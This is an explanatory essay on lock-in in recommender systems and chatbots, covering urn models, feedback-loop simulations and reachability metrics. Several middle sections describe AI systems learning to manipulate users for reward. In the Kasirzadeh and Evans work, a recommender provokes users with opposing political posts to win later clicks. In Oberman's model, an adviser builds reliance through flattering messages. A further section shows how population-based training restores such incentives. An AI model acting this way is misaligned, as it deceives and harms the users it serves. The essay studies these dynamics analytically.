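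A model with two thresholds can describe the football fan's betting. The pressure on him is positive when it pushes him towards betting, negative when it pushes him away from it, as a blocking app or a watchful spouse might, and 0 when there is none. Suppose he starts to bet when the pressure reaches 6 and, once he has started, stops only when it falls to −2. Before his feed changed, the pressure was 0 and he did not bet. The feed raises it to 7 and he starts. The feed then drops every betting post, which brings the pressure back to 0, but he goes on betting. At any pressure between −2 and 6, whether he bets depends on his history.

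If he stopped at +2 instead, removing the posts would be enough. With the threshold at −2, he needs a push in the other direction, a small-scale version of David's outside force. Whether he is locked in depends on how hard that push is to arrange. If a free blocking app that takes five minutes to install provides that push, there is hysteresis but no lock-in.

A change can also fade so slowly that it looks permanent. If an effect halves every four weeks, 71% of it is left after two weeks, about 12% after twelve weeks and almost nothing after a year. Researchers who follow people for only two weeks will find it hard to tell such an effect from one that never fades. It is more informative to compare the effect of turning a feed on with the effect of turning it off. Researchers have done this on X and found that the two effects were not equal and opposite.

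### Return to what?

As used so far, "return" could mean going back to the user's earlier state or moving to the state the user would have reached by now without the influence. For an adult, the two are nearly the same over two weeks but can differ greatly over longer periods.

Suppose a girl starts using a video feed at thirteen, when she draws for six hours a week. At eighteen she draws for one hour a week. Her feed is then switched off for good, and a year later she draws for three hours a week. She takes no interest in the news at any of these three ages.

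Compared with her earlier state, she has recovered two of the five hours of drawing she lost. But many children draw less as they grow up. If she would be drawing for three hours at nineteen without ever having seen the feed, she is back at her baseline, and the remaining drop is a normal part of growing up. With news, the same comparison could miss a loss. Her interest hasn't changed since she was thirteen, so comparing before and after shows no change to reverse. But if she would have begun to follow politics at sixteen without the feed, the feed has kept her from developing that interest.

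For a person, the baseline is usually a better standard than the earlier state, because nobody would want to turn a nineteen-year-old back into a thirteen-year-old. The earlier state is still useful for a profile, because an operator can save a copy and restore it exactly. The girl may want neither, and might prefer to give up drawing and learn the guitar. Being able to do that matters more to her than returning to any particular state.

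Nobody observes a baseline. Liebowitz and Margolis object that no one can refute the claim that electric cars might have been better than petrol cars by now if manufacturers had worked on them since about 1900, because no one knows what engineers would have learned. David agrees that such comparisons are difficult, and adds that they have to cover whole paths, not only where the paths end. The girl, for example, may be back on her baseline at nineteen, but she has still missed several years of drawing.

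Unlike historians, researchers who study feeds can randomly assign people to have a feed or go without, and use the average of those without it as the baseline for the rest. This works for groups, but it can't establish what one particular girl would have become without a feed. A five-year trial that randomly gives feeds to thirteen-year-olds also seems unlikely.

### One user and a whole population

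An individual can often leave a state in which a population is stuck. A programmer who commented on *How bad is QWERTY really*, a review of the keyboard evidence on the forum LessWrong, had switched to Dvorak out of curiosity after reading *The Fable of the Keys* and recalls getting back to full speed within about six months. QWERTY remained the standard. On Arthur's island even the individual is stuck, because a driver who changed sides alone would face oncoming traffic.

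Individual users can also be locked in while the audience as a whole keeps changing. For example, every listener over forty might be unable to lose a taste for the music a service led them to like, while new listeners with different tastes arrive each year.

A population can also lose the means to change course while its members are doing well. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, compare the histories of four technologies that were supposed to act for their users, including spam filters and ad blockers. Spam filtering made inboxes much better, but there was a collapse in the organised capacity to challenge how it worked. Ad blockers were affected by a redesign of Chrome's extension system that Google announced in 2019. Extensions had been able to inspect and stop each request as it was made, but now had to submit their rules in advance, and Google limited how many rules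 could be active. Google didn't ban any ad blockers, and a person who minds the change can switch to Firefox, which kept the old system, so few individuals are locked in by the standard of ordinary effort. But Gamba and colleagues argue that where companies controlled the infrastructure and set the standards behind closed doors, users as a group lost influence that was hard to regain. Other researchers have modelled how a whole population could become locked in as people and language models keep learning from each other.

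The difference affects what an experiment can show. When the girl's feed is switched off at eighteen, her friends still have theirs and still talk about what they saw. A trial that switches off a few thousand people's feeds also leaves everyone else's running, and newspapers and video makers remain adapted to them. It can show whether individuals recover while others keep their feeds. A population that gave up its feeds together might recover more, or might have less to return to because local newspapers had closed.

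## How feedback between user and system produces lock-in

Suppose a feed has only two topics, A and B. It picks the topic of each post at random, and each topic's chance of being picked equals its share of the user's past clicks. The user likes both topics equally and clicks on every post. The count starts at one click for each topic.

The first post is equally likely to be A or B. If it is A, the count becomes 2 to 1 and the next post is A with probability 2/3. The sequence A, A, B has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The sequence A, B, A has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12. Order never matters, so every sequence of n posts with k on topic A has the same probability, k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences, and multiplying the two gives

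P(k posts on A out of n) = 1/(n + 1)

The result doesn't depend on k, so after 1,000 posts, the user is as likely to have seen 50 posts on A as 500 or 950. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn, after a version with coloured balls.

The share of A eventually settles at a level set by early accidents. Two people with identical tastes can end up with feeds that are 15% and 80% A, and anyone who read their histories would conclude that they wanted different things. The share also gets harder to move as the history grows. If a user who never preferred A has 900 clicks on A and 100 on B, and keeps clicking on everything, the share of A will almost certainly stay between 87% and 93% for good, with nothing to pull it back to half.

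Now suppose the same user tires of A and clicks only on B. Ignoring a post on A adds nothing to either count. When B has b clicks, its chance of appearing is b/(900 + b), so the next post on B takes (900 + b)/b recommendations on average. B reaches half of the feed when it has 900 clicks, so the expected wait is the sum of these terms from b = 100 to b = 899:

800 + 900 × (1/100 + 1/101 + … + 1/899) ≈ 800 + 900 × 2.202 ≈ 2,780

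The user has to click on 800 posts about B and scroll past almost 2,000 about A. Progress is especially slow at the start, since it takes about 860 recommendations to raise B's share from 10% to 20%. A user with only 90 clicks on A and 10 on B would need about 280 recommendations in all.

Whether this counts as lock-in depends on the limits of time and effort set in the definition. Someone who sees 200 posts a day reaches half in two weeks, but someone who sees ten a day needs nine months. The urn also keeps every click permanently, and letting old clicks expire would shorten the wait. Still, change is easier in the urn than in a feed that always shows the topic with the most clicks, where a user who now wants B would never see it and so could never click on it.

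### Narrowing that nobody planned

The urn uses data from one person, while most recommenders pool data from many. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates 100 users whose tastes never change. In each round, ten new items arrive and each user picks one item they have not had before. Their choice depends on how much they expect to enjoy the item, which they judge quite accurately, and on how high it ranks in the recommended list. The system has data only on what users picked.

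Chaney and colleagues compared several common types of recommender with an ideal one that knows exactly how much each user would enjoy each item. They measured overlap by pairing each user with the person the system considered most similar, then dividing the number of items both had picked by the number at least one had picked. For two people with ten items each and five in common, this gives 5/15. People with similar tastes should pick some of the same items, so the relevant baseline is the overlap under the ideal recommender.

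When a system trained only once, its users became slightly more alike than was ideal, but the effect soon faded. When it retrained every round on behaviour that its own recommendations had shaped, this excess similarity kept growing without increasing users' enjoyment. This happened with every recommender except one that recommended at random. The users who lost the most potential enjoyment were generally those whose choices had converged most, so an average over all users would understate the harm to people with unusual tastes.

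Feedback makes identical people diverge in the urn model and different people converge in this simulation. Both errors come from treating a click as evidence of taste when it partly reflects what the system showed. Chaney and colleagues suggest logging recommendations along with behaviour, so that engineers can correct for their influence. In a preliminary test, reweighting the data to make this correction raised enjoyment and reduced the excess similarity.

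Tastes are fixed in this simulation, so the damage is limited to the profile and what people miss. Other models let tastes change. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) represents a user's interest in each item as a number, positive for liking and negative for dislike. This number can change after the system shows the item. In the simplest case, it rises if the user clicks and falls if the user ignores the item. Someone who likes football a little then clicks on it slightly more often than not, comes to like it more, and clicks even more often.

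They call interests degenerate if they move arbitrarily far from where they started. Under weak degeneracy interests keep reaching new extremes but may come back in between, and under strong degeneracy they leave and never return. Jiang and colleagues prove that the strong kind follows if three things hold:

- The system goes on showing the item for ever.
- No single step is larger than some fixed size.
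- Very high interest tends to rise, and very low interest to fall, by at least some minimum amount on average.

Weak degeneracy is easy to satisfy. Given random steps of a fixed size and unlimited time, even an interest that the model constantly pulls back to the middle will satisfy it, because a long enough run of steps in one direction will eventually happen. Only strong degeneracy resembles lock-in, and it depends entirely on the assumption that strong interests reinforce themselves. If people get bored instead, interest settles at a stable level.

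Jiang and colleagues also simulated a user with 100 available items, where the system showed five at a time. The user's interest in each item changed at its own rate, and for some items clicking reduced it. Under four of the five recommenders they tested, the five items with the strongest reinforcement soon became both the user's strongest interests and the only items shown. The fifth recommender picked items at random, and interests still drifted, but much more slowly. They conclude that whether interests become ever more extreme depends on the user's psychology, while the recommender determines how quickly this happens.

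Adding a little noise to a recommender that knew the user's interests perfectly made those interests run away faster, because the noise turned up items that hooked the user more quickly than the current favourites. Only larger amounts of noise slowed the process. Steadily adding new items worked better, at least for recommenders that explored them, because no item then came up often enough for the user's interest in it to run away. But an "item" in this model can also be a whole category. A thousand new football clips won't restrain a growing obsession with football, and new categories are much harder to supply. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) criticises the model for treating users and items as independent, when real recommenders work by exploiting the connections between them.

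In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) analyse a recommender designed as if tastes were fixed, although each recommendation shifts the user's taste slightly towards what was recommended. They replace the random sequence of recommendations with equations for its average course, and look for the points where system and user both stop changing. This can show where a process is heading without simulating every path.

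A version with one user and two genres shows how the method works. Let taste x run from −1 (only pop) to 1 (only jazz). If each track pulls x towards itself, x settles at the average of what the feed plays. Suppose the system has estimated x correctly and plays jazz with probability eᵃˣ/(eᵃˣ + e⁻ᵃˣ), where a larger a means that it sticks more closely to the apparent favourite. The average track is then tanh(ax), so taste can only settle where

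x = tanh(ax)

If a is 1 or less, the only solution is x = 0, an even mix. If a is 2, the even mix is unstable, and the listener drifts to about 0.96 or −0.96 and hears one genre 98% of the time. A small change in a setting can therefore make a listener with mixed tastes strongly favour whichever genre happened to get ahead. Lankireddy and colleagues find a similar pattern in their fuller model, where algorithms that exploit more can polarise users' tastes. They also show that under certain conditions the system still learns those tastes correctly, so accurate predictions don't prove that it left them unchanged.

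### When changing the user pays

None of these systems gains from planning to change its users, and most would follow the same rule if users' tastes were fixed. The exception is a recommender in the simulation by Jiang and colleagues that ranks items by how quickly the user's interest in them grows, not by how much the user likes them now. This ranking gets the most clicks in the long run, and it also drives interests to extremes the fastest.

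A system that predicts clicks can improve its score by modelling users more accurately or by making them easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when software learns to make users easier to predict. It defines an incentive as present if some behaviour would raise the score, and as hidden if the learner behaves as though the incentive were absent. A recommender scored only on the next click may have an incentive to change its users but never learn to act on it.

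One experiment used a small game in which a program chooses each round to cooperate or defect, and its choice affects its score in the next round. Cooperating costs half a point now and adds one point in the next round. A program that counts only the current round should always defect, while one that values the next round's points at a fraction γ of the current round's should cooperate whenever γ is above one half. A recommender faces the same choice if it can show a less appealing post today that makes the user easier to please tomorrow.

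Simple short-sighted programs almost never cooperated, which is what their designers would want. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, population-based training, which trains many copies side by side and regularly overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best. The programs then often cooperated, even though each still learned only from the current round. A copy that cooperated in the last round has a higher score in this one, so it is more likely to survive. The outer loop therefore restored the long-term incentive without any change to the reward. In a toy news recommender, whose designers had assumed that showing an article raises interest in its topic, the same loop improved accuracy but made users' interests change faster and further.

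A company that says it optimises only for immediate responses may still run several ranking models for months and keep the one with the best retention. The company is then doing by hand roughly what the outer loop does. It could select the model that changes users most, even if no model's objective includes changing them.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) examines systems designed with a long horizon. It defines a system as exploiting user tampering if it sometimes recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend if recommendations had no effect on people's preferences. This definition is useful because it distinguishes a plan that takes advantage of users' malleability from narrowing that happens without such a plan.

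Kasirzadeh and Evans simulate a recommender that shows a user 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a reward for each click. The five kinds of user, from strong left to strong right, start with different chances of clicking on each source. Following some studies of social media, the simulation assumes that posts from the opposing side make people more attached to their own. With left-wing users, the trained system spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring their political leaning. It then showed them mainly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on, and afterwards got more clicks from left-wing posts than it could have at the start. The system tampered with every kind of user except the centrist.

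A simplified calculation shows why the length of the session matters. The strong left user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for a right-wing one. Suppose, as an invented figure, that each right-wing post multiplies the user's chance of clicking on a left-wing post by 1.1, up to the simulation's ceiling of 75%. Thirty left-wing posts would get 12 clicks on average, while seven right-wing posts followed by 23 left-wing ones would get about 18. Provoking the user with right-wing posts lowers the average number of clicks in a session of eight posts or fewer, but can raise it in a session of nine or more.

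Kasirzadeh and Evans deliberately used a basic learning method that is guaranteed to find the best policy eventually. Their result therefore shows that tampering was the best policy in this small world, but not whether the far larger systems on real platforms would find a similar policy. An operator could also directly reward a system for manipulating users, rather than leaving it to discover manipulation on its own. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, trained simulated recommenders with such incentives, and says that the work is not meant to prove that anyone is doing this now.

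### What a short horizon gives up

One remedy is to reward the system only for the user's next response. This removes the incentive to provoke someone now for the sake of later clicks, as long as no outer loop restores it. But it also removes the incentive to do anything else whose benefits come slowly. A music service with this short horizon has nothing to gain from playing a difficult composer whom a listener would love after a month, and a news service has no reason to hold back a misleading headline that gets a click today but drives the reader away later. The Pinterest team described earlier turned to longer-term rewards partly because chasing immediate reactions can have this effect.

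A short horizon also doesn't prevent unplanned narrowing. Jiang and colleagues modelled an entirely short-sighted recommender with perfect knowledge of the user's current interests, and those interests still drifted without limit. Krueger and colleagues distinguish having no incentive to change people's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer the former, because people should be free to change their minds after a good argument. Other researchers keep the long horizon and penalise shifts in preference, which has its own difficulties.

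### Chatbots that learn from the people they advise

A chatbot can be part of a similar loop. People consult it, its answers affect what they believe, and the company trains the next version partly on what they write. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this with a group of people estimating a quantity. Each person makes their own noisy observations, which would eventually lead them to the right answer. They also consult a language model whose answers combine everyone's beliefs. People treat these answers as independent evidence, although the answers already include their own beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice. Their inflated confidence then feeds into the model's next answers, which pass it back to them.

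The outcome depends on how much each side trusts the other. Let N − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the weight that the language model gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the language model's. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group certainly fails to converge on the truth if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Below this threshold, the influence of old opinions fades and new observations prevail. Above it, confidence grows exponentially while evidence accumulates only at a steady rate, so errors from the first few rounds outweigh all later evidence. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. But people and systems probably give each voice less weight as the group grows, so a large population need not be over it.

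Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played people with opinions on a political or social question. In each round, these agents consulted an "authority", another copy of the model that had read all their opinions. On all four questions tested, the agents' opinions converged near one end of the scale. This hardly shows lock-in in the sense of resisting evidence, because the agents never received any new evidence. They were also told how far to trust the authority.

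The WildChat dataset records about 838,000 real conversations that 167,000 people had with versions of ChatGPT over roughly a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Over time, variety in these subjects fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards each of the three times a newer version replaced an older one. In a separate analysis of the most active users, which controlled for user identity, the results were in the same direction on all six measures but statistically significant on only two.

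This evidence is suggestive at best. People may use a new version of a chatbot for different things, and the topics they type into it are a poor guide to what they believe. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and say they don't know why variety drops when versions change. They propose randomised trials, which chatbot companies are best placed to run.

### An adviser that invests in reliance

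Someone who asks an assistant for driving directions may check them at first, stop checking because they are usually right, and a year later be unable to find the way alone. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, uses this example to introduce a model of an adviser that can do nothing but talk. The user's reliance, ε, is the share of occasions on which they do what the adviser says. It changes from one round to the next according to

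ε(next) = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

where δ is how quickly reliance fades and η is how strongly the latest message builds it. A message can build reliance by being flattering or especially engaging, for example. Because η multiplies 1 − ε, each further message has less left to gain.

The adviser's reward is the user's approval. In every round it can give a plainly helpful answer, or a slightly less useful one that builds reliance. Oberman assumes that people who already rely on the adviser question its answers less and rate them more highly, so lost approval now can buy approval later. In his main example, a reliance-building message costs 0.1 of approval, reliance doesn't fade, and the first such message adds 0.01 to approval in every later round. If the adviser values each round at γ times the one before, the message pays when

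0.01 × (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = 0.01 × γ/(1 − γ) > 0.1

which requires γ above 10/11, or about 0.909. An adviser with γ = 0.95 is patient enough. Oberman's formulas imply that it will build reliance for 64 rounds in a row and then stop, with the user following its advice about 47% of the time.

Short sessions can remove the adviser's incentive to build reliance. If reliance returns to zero after each session, a message that builds it in the first round can increase the adviser's reward only until that session ends. With γ = 0.95, this gain is about 0.097 in a session of fifteen rounds and 0.102 in one of sixteen. Sending the message reduces the reward by 0.1, so the adviser's best strategy never includes building reliance in fifteen-round sessions but does in sixteen-round ones. The same software with the same reward can therefore be harmless in one product and manipulative in another where reliance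 lasts longer before resetting.

A safety check at launch would miss this because the user ignores the adviser at that stage and could turn down any single message, as with the thirty prompts discussed earlier. Oberman shows that a fixed cap on reliance limits how much control the user can still lose, but it may leave the adviser with an incentive to build reliance up to the cap. Neither a cap nor a reset recovers what the user has already lost, such as the football fan's savings.

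The result about resets depends on the generous assumption that wiping an assistant's memory clears the user's reliance along with their profile. Reliance is the user's own habit, and someone who trusted the assistant yesterday will probably still trust it today. Oberman acknowledges that a user can start a session already trusting the adviser, and that their unaided skill may decline in a way a reset can't repair. The model also leaves out people who use the advice to form a better plan of their own, which may be the main reason many users ask for it.

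### What the models assume about recovery

The main objection to this work is that most of it is simulation or theory. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that users in their news environment change "by construction", and much the same is true of the other models in which tastes change. These models show what would happen if people responded to recommendations in a certain way. Evidence from real services is mixed. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of the film site MovieLens, which found that both recommendations and viewing narrowed over time, and a study of Facebook, which found that users' own choices did more than the algorithm to create echo chambers. According to Qiu and colleagues, systematic reviews of echo chambers have reached no definite conclusion.

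The models are still useful for working out what to measure, such as how much one showing changes a person's interest. They are least informative about reversibility, because each of them settles by assumption what happens to a person when the influence stops:

| Model | What changes | If the influence stops |
|---|---|---|
| Chaney and colleagues | Profiles and choices, but never tastes | Users choose by the tastes they always had |
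| Jiang and colleagues, Krueger and colleagues, Lankireddy and colleagues, Kasirzadeh and Evans | Tastes, when the system shows something | Tastes stay where they are for ever |
| Qiu and colleagues (equations) | Beliefs, through the language model's summary | People go straight back to what their own observations support |
| Oberman | Reliance on advice | Reliance fades at the rate δ, which is zero in the main example |

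By the definition used here, the false beliefs in Qiu and colleagues' equations are not locked in, because they disappear once people stop consulting the language model. The extreme tastes in the second row persist after the system is withdrawn, but only because those models include no way for a taste to fade.

How quickly a change in people fades also affects whether a system benefits from causing it. If reliance in Oberman's example faded by a tenth each round, the later gains from a reliance-building message could never make up for the loss from sending it, however patient the adviser was.

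## Measuring whether a recommender leaves a way out

Researchers usually measure how narrow a feed is by sorting its items into categories, such as film genres or video topics, and describing the mix. If f_c is the share of the feed that belongs to category c, the entropy of the feed is

H = −Σ f_c × log₂ f_c

Entropy is 0 when every item in the feed belongs to one category and highest when all categories have equal shares. Coverage is the number of categories in the feed divided by the number in the catalogue. A simpler measure is the most common category's share of the feed.

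On a service with ten categories, a feed of twenty videos might have ten about football, five about news and five about music. Its entropy is then 1.5 bits, its coverage 30% and its top share 50%. If all twenty videos were about football, the entropy would be 0 bits, the coverage 10% and the top share 100%.

Suppose two people get the all-football feed. One loves football and skips everything else. The other is sick of it and has spent the past month skipping football videos, with no effect. All three measures give the same result for both people, although only the second is stuck. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles*, criticise most existing measures for this flaw. In their test with simulated users, changing the users' behaviour could affect the diversity of their feeds more than changing the recommender.

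Some studies use coverage to classify users as inside or outside a filter bubble. *Simulating Filter Bubble on Short-video Recommender System with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) counts a user as inside one if they watch fewer categories than the median user. Under this rule, no more than half of users can be in a bubble, and the classifications would not change if everyone's feed lost half its categories. *A Large-scale Dataset with Behavior, Attributes, and Content of Mobile Short-video Platform* (2025) also compares users with the median, using seven days of real data. The share in a bubble stayed stable among people who watched at least three videos a day and rose among those who watched fewer. But someone who watches two videos a day can't cover more than two categories a day, so this measure may partly reflect light use.

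The two football viewers differ in what would happen if they changed their behaviour. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who gets almost nothing but cat videos. One can ask whether the feed would be broader today if the user had reacted badly to cat videos in the past, and whether it will change if the user starts watching dog videos now. Sharma and colleagues argue that if reacting badly would have broadened the feed, its narrowness doesn't show a violation of the user's agency. This seems premature, because a feed narrowed by the user's own behaviour can still be hard to leave. The question about dog videos matters more for lock-in.

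### Reachability

Dean, Rich and Recht (2019), in *Recommendations and User Agency*, turned that question into a calculation. Let r_u be the ratings a user has given so far, and let M(r_u) be all the sets of ratings that the user could change them to. The recommender is a rule π that takes a set of ratings and returns a list of items. For each item i, the problem is to

minimise cost(r; r_u) over all r in M(r_u), subject to i being in π(r)

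The user can reach item i if this problem has a solution. The cost measures how hard the change would be. In the simplest version, it is the distance between the new ratings and the old ones or, for items the user hasn't rated yet, between the new ratings and the system's predictions.

M depends on the design of the service. Some services let users edit their whole history, while others only let them react to the next few recommendations.

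A user's recourse is the percentage of unseen items that they can reach, and its difficulty is the average effort needed to reach them. The availability of a catalogue is the percentage of its items that at least one user can reach. These measures don't require predicting users' behaviour, because they cover every action users could take.

### A film that nobody can be shown

Dean and colleagues analysed linear recommenders, which describe each user and each item by a short list of numbers, called a vector. To score an item for a user, the software multiplies the corresponding numbers in their two vectors and adds the results. A "top-1" recommender shows the item with the highest score.

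Suppose a service has four films. The first number in each vector describes how funny the film is and the second how romantic. A user's numbers describe how much they like each quality. The table gives the scores for four users:

| Film | User (1, 0) | User (1, 1) | User (−1, −1) | User (0.2, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |
| B (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |
| C (−1, −1) | −1 | −2 | 2 | −0.4 |
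| D (0.2, 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.08 |

Film D, a mildly funny romance, never wins, even for the user whose vector is identical to its own. No other user would help. D's vector is a weighted average of the other three:

0.4 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 1) + 0.2 × (−1, −1) = (0.2, 0.2)

If we draw the films as points on paper, A, B and C are the corners of a triangle and D lies inside it. D's score is therefore a weighted average of the other three films' scores, with the same weights for every user, so it can't be higher than the highest of those scores.

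In general, a top-1 linear recommender can show only the items at the corners of the convex hull of the item vectors. For points on paper, the convex hull is the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around all of them. If D's vector were (0.6, 0.6), D would be at a corner and would have the top score, 1.2, for the user (1, 1).

Nobody decided to hide D, but the recommender will never offer it while the other three films are also on offer.

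Most services show several items at a time and leave out those the user has already seen. Both practices help D get recommended. A user with the vector (1, −0.1) scores A at 1, D at 0.18 and the other two below zero, so D would appear in a list of two. Once this user has watched A, D ranks first. Dean and colleagues allow for this by testing whether an item could appear in a longer list. For example, if an item can't reach the top 105, a service that shows five items at a time will never recommend it to someone who has seen fewer than 100.

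An item that a recommender can show to some users may be unreachable for others. Suppose a user's old ratings fix the second number in their vector at −1, and their reactions to new films can change only the first number, t. Film A then scores t, B scores −1 and C scores 1 − t. For B to score highest, t would have to be both below −1 and above 2, which is impossible. The recommender can therefore never show this user B while A and C are on offer, whatever the user does.

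Letting users control more ratings solves this problem. Dean and colleagues prove that a user can reach every available item if they can change as many ratings as there are numbers in the vector, provided that the rated items differ enough and a rating can take any value. More complex models use longer vectors, so their users need to control more ratings. Real ratings stop at five stars, so the proof somewhat overstates what users can reach.

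### Film ratings and the limits of possibility

Dean and colleagues tested these ideas on the MovieLens 10M dataset, which has about 10 million ratings of 10,681 films. When each user and film was represented by a vector of 16 numbers, only about 60% of films were available to users who had seen fewer than 100. With 256 or 512 numbers, about 99% were available. They checked only whether a film would be recommended to a user whose vector matches the film's own, so the true percentages may be higher.

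The unavailable films tended to have fewer and lower ratings, though some were as popular as films the system could recommend. Dean and colleagues point out that unavailability may reinforce itself, because people are less likely to rate a film the system never recommends, so it may stay unavailable when the model is retrained.

They also calculated recourse for 100 randomly chosen users, counting only the 1,000 most-rated films. When users could edit their whole history, those with longer histories could reach more films, up to a limit. When users couldn't edit their history and could only react to five new films, those with longer histories could reach slightly fewer. Users could reach slightly more films by reacting to five random films than by reacting to the five with the highest predicted ratings.

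The main weakness of reachability is that it can count routes that nobody would take. To reach a documentary, a user might have to give one star to ten comedies they love. The cost function is supposed to account for this, but distance from predicted ratings is a crude measure of how much trouble someone would go to. Dean and colleagues warn that with an unrealistic cost function, their analysis "may lend an appearance of fairness without substance". Finding that an item is unreachable is more informative than finding that it is reachable, because it shows that no combination of permitted actions would get the user there, whereas a reachable item may be reachable only in theory.

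### Adding chance

Many recommenders choose partly at random, so asking whether an item can come first is too strict. Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021), in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, ask instead how likely a user could make it. They define

ρ* = the highest probability of being recommended item i that the user can achieve by any permitted action

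The lift is ρ* divided by the probability of getting the item without special effort. A lift of 1 means the user's actions can't make the item more likely.

In their main setting, the recommender picks an item with score s with probability proportional to e^(βs), so a larger β means less randomness. In the example above, the user (1, 1) gets film D with a probability of 21% if β is 1 and 2.4% if β is 5. More randomness makes D more likely to appear, but it also weakens the user's control. Someone who wants film A and manages to change their vector to (1, 0) gets it 98% of the time if β is 5, but only 51% if β is 1. A completely random feed makes every item reachable but gives the user no control over what appears.

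Tests on film ratings showed the same trade-off. Adding randomness gave more films a better chance of being recommended than if the system picked films uniformly at random, but it reduced users' lift.

The type of recommender also mattered. Curmei and colleagues compared matrix factorisation, which learns vectors like those above, with a neighbourhood model, which scores a film by the user's ratings of similar films. In the neighbourhood model, reacting to the films at the top of the list had little effect, because those films were all alike and affected only other films like them. Editing the history had much more effect. This is a problem for users of such a feed, since they often only react to what comes next.

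They then compared films' average ratings with how likely the system was to recommend them. When users made no special effort, the rank correlation was 0.87 for matrix factorisation and 0.95 for the neighbourhood model. When users did everything they could to get each film, it fell to 0.57 for matrix factorisation but only to 0.94 for the neighbourhood model. So the neighbourhood model's bias towards popular films would persist whatever users did.

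Curmei and colleagues prove that a recommender can make every item reachable without making its predictions worse. Their method adds one more number to each item's vector so that all the vectors have the same length, which puts every item at a corner of the hull. The four films become (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1), (−1, −1, 0) and (0.2, 0.2, 1.39). Every user's third number starts at 0, so the addition changes none of the predictions. But if a user moves to (0, 0, 1), the predicted score is now 1.39 for D and 1 or less for the other films.

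However, the third number doesn't describe anything about the films. To raise it, a user would have to rate at least three films in a pattern they have no way of knowing. The proof shows that a recommender can be accurate without making items unreachable, but it doesn't give users a route they would find.

### More than one round

Dean and Curmei's calculations cover a single round of changes, but leaving a topic can take weeks. Sharma and colleagues extend reachability to several rounds, in each of which the user reacts to a recommendation and the system updates. On a MovieLens dataset, users could raise an item's probability more in five rounds than in one. They could raise it less with a recurrent neural network, which reads the history in order, than with matrix factorisation. Large feeds such as X's and LinkedIn's also use neural networks that read a user's history, so results for simpler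 models may overstate how much control users of these feeds have. Five rounds is still a very short time for someone who scrolls through hundreds of posts a day.

In *Can We Steer the Black-Box?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried a longer search, using software agents that run on a language model. The agents see only the recommendations and choose what to click, trying to find as many items of a given type as possible within a fixed number of rounds. After 200 rounds, the best group of agents had levelled off at about 55% of the target items. In a 20-round test on films, the agents found 19.6% of the war films but only 6.8% of the 44 film noir titles. They also found only 6.4% of the romances, although there were 471. Zhou and colleagues suggest that romances are too varied to form a clear target for the recommender.

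They take the 55% as a strict upper limit on what users can find. This goes further than the evidence, because a failed search, unlike the convex hull argument for film D, doesn't prove that there is no route. But these agents searched purposefully and pooled their discoveries, so one ordinary person would probably find less.

Zhou and colleagues also gave some agents a strong existing preference and had them steer the recommendations towards a different one. The recommendations hardly moved at first, then shifted decisively around the ninth round. Measuring how long a change takes is more useful for studying lock-in than recording only whether it happens. Nine rounds is encouraging, though an account with ten years of clicks might need many more.

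### Bubble Escape Potential

Feng and colleagues propose a measure, Bubble Escape Potential (BEP), that compares users who try to get out of their bubble with users who don't. They used a language model to play 200 users, whose tastes it inferred from real viewing or buying histories. In one run, they instructed these users to broaden their horizons and watch a few films outside their usual taste. In another, the same users relied on the recommender to match their taste. Each run lasted eight rounds, and the recommender retrained on the users' choices after every round.

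In each round, Feng and colleagues counted the different categories recommended to each user and calculated

BEP = total for the users who try to broaden / total for the users who conform

Feng and colleagues then averaged this over the eight rounds. If the users who tried to broaden their feeds got 12 categories on average and the others got 9.6, the BEP would be 1.25. A value of 1 would mean that trying made no difference, and the researchers treat lower values as a sign of a more severe bubble.

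On film data, TiCoSeRec, a sequential recommender that uses the order of a user's choices, had a BEP of 1.24 and placed a film the user had watched in its top 20 about 26% of the time. A random recommender had a BEP of 1.35 but almost never included the right film. With milder instructions, TiCoSeRec's BEP fell to 1.05 and the random recommender's to 1.20. Among four other recommenders, tested on both films and books, the more accurate ones also generally had lower BEPs. Caser, which is also sequential, was more accurate than the three that ignore order (matrix factorisation, LightGCN and DiffRec) but had a lower BEP.

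The BEP score for random recommendations is hard to reconcile with what BEP is meant to measure. A random recommender ignores what users do, so trying to escape should make no difference and its BEP should be about 1. The most likely explanation is that the users told to broaden their horizons were also set to the highest level of activity and the others to the lowest. The more active users probably looked through more pages and so came across more categories. If so, part of every BEP value reflects how much users looked at rather than how the recommender responded. A fairer test would show both groups the same number of items.

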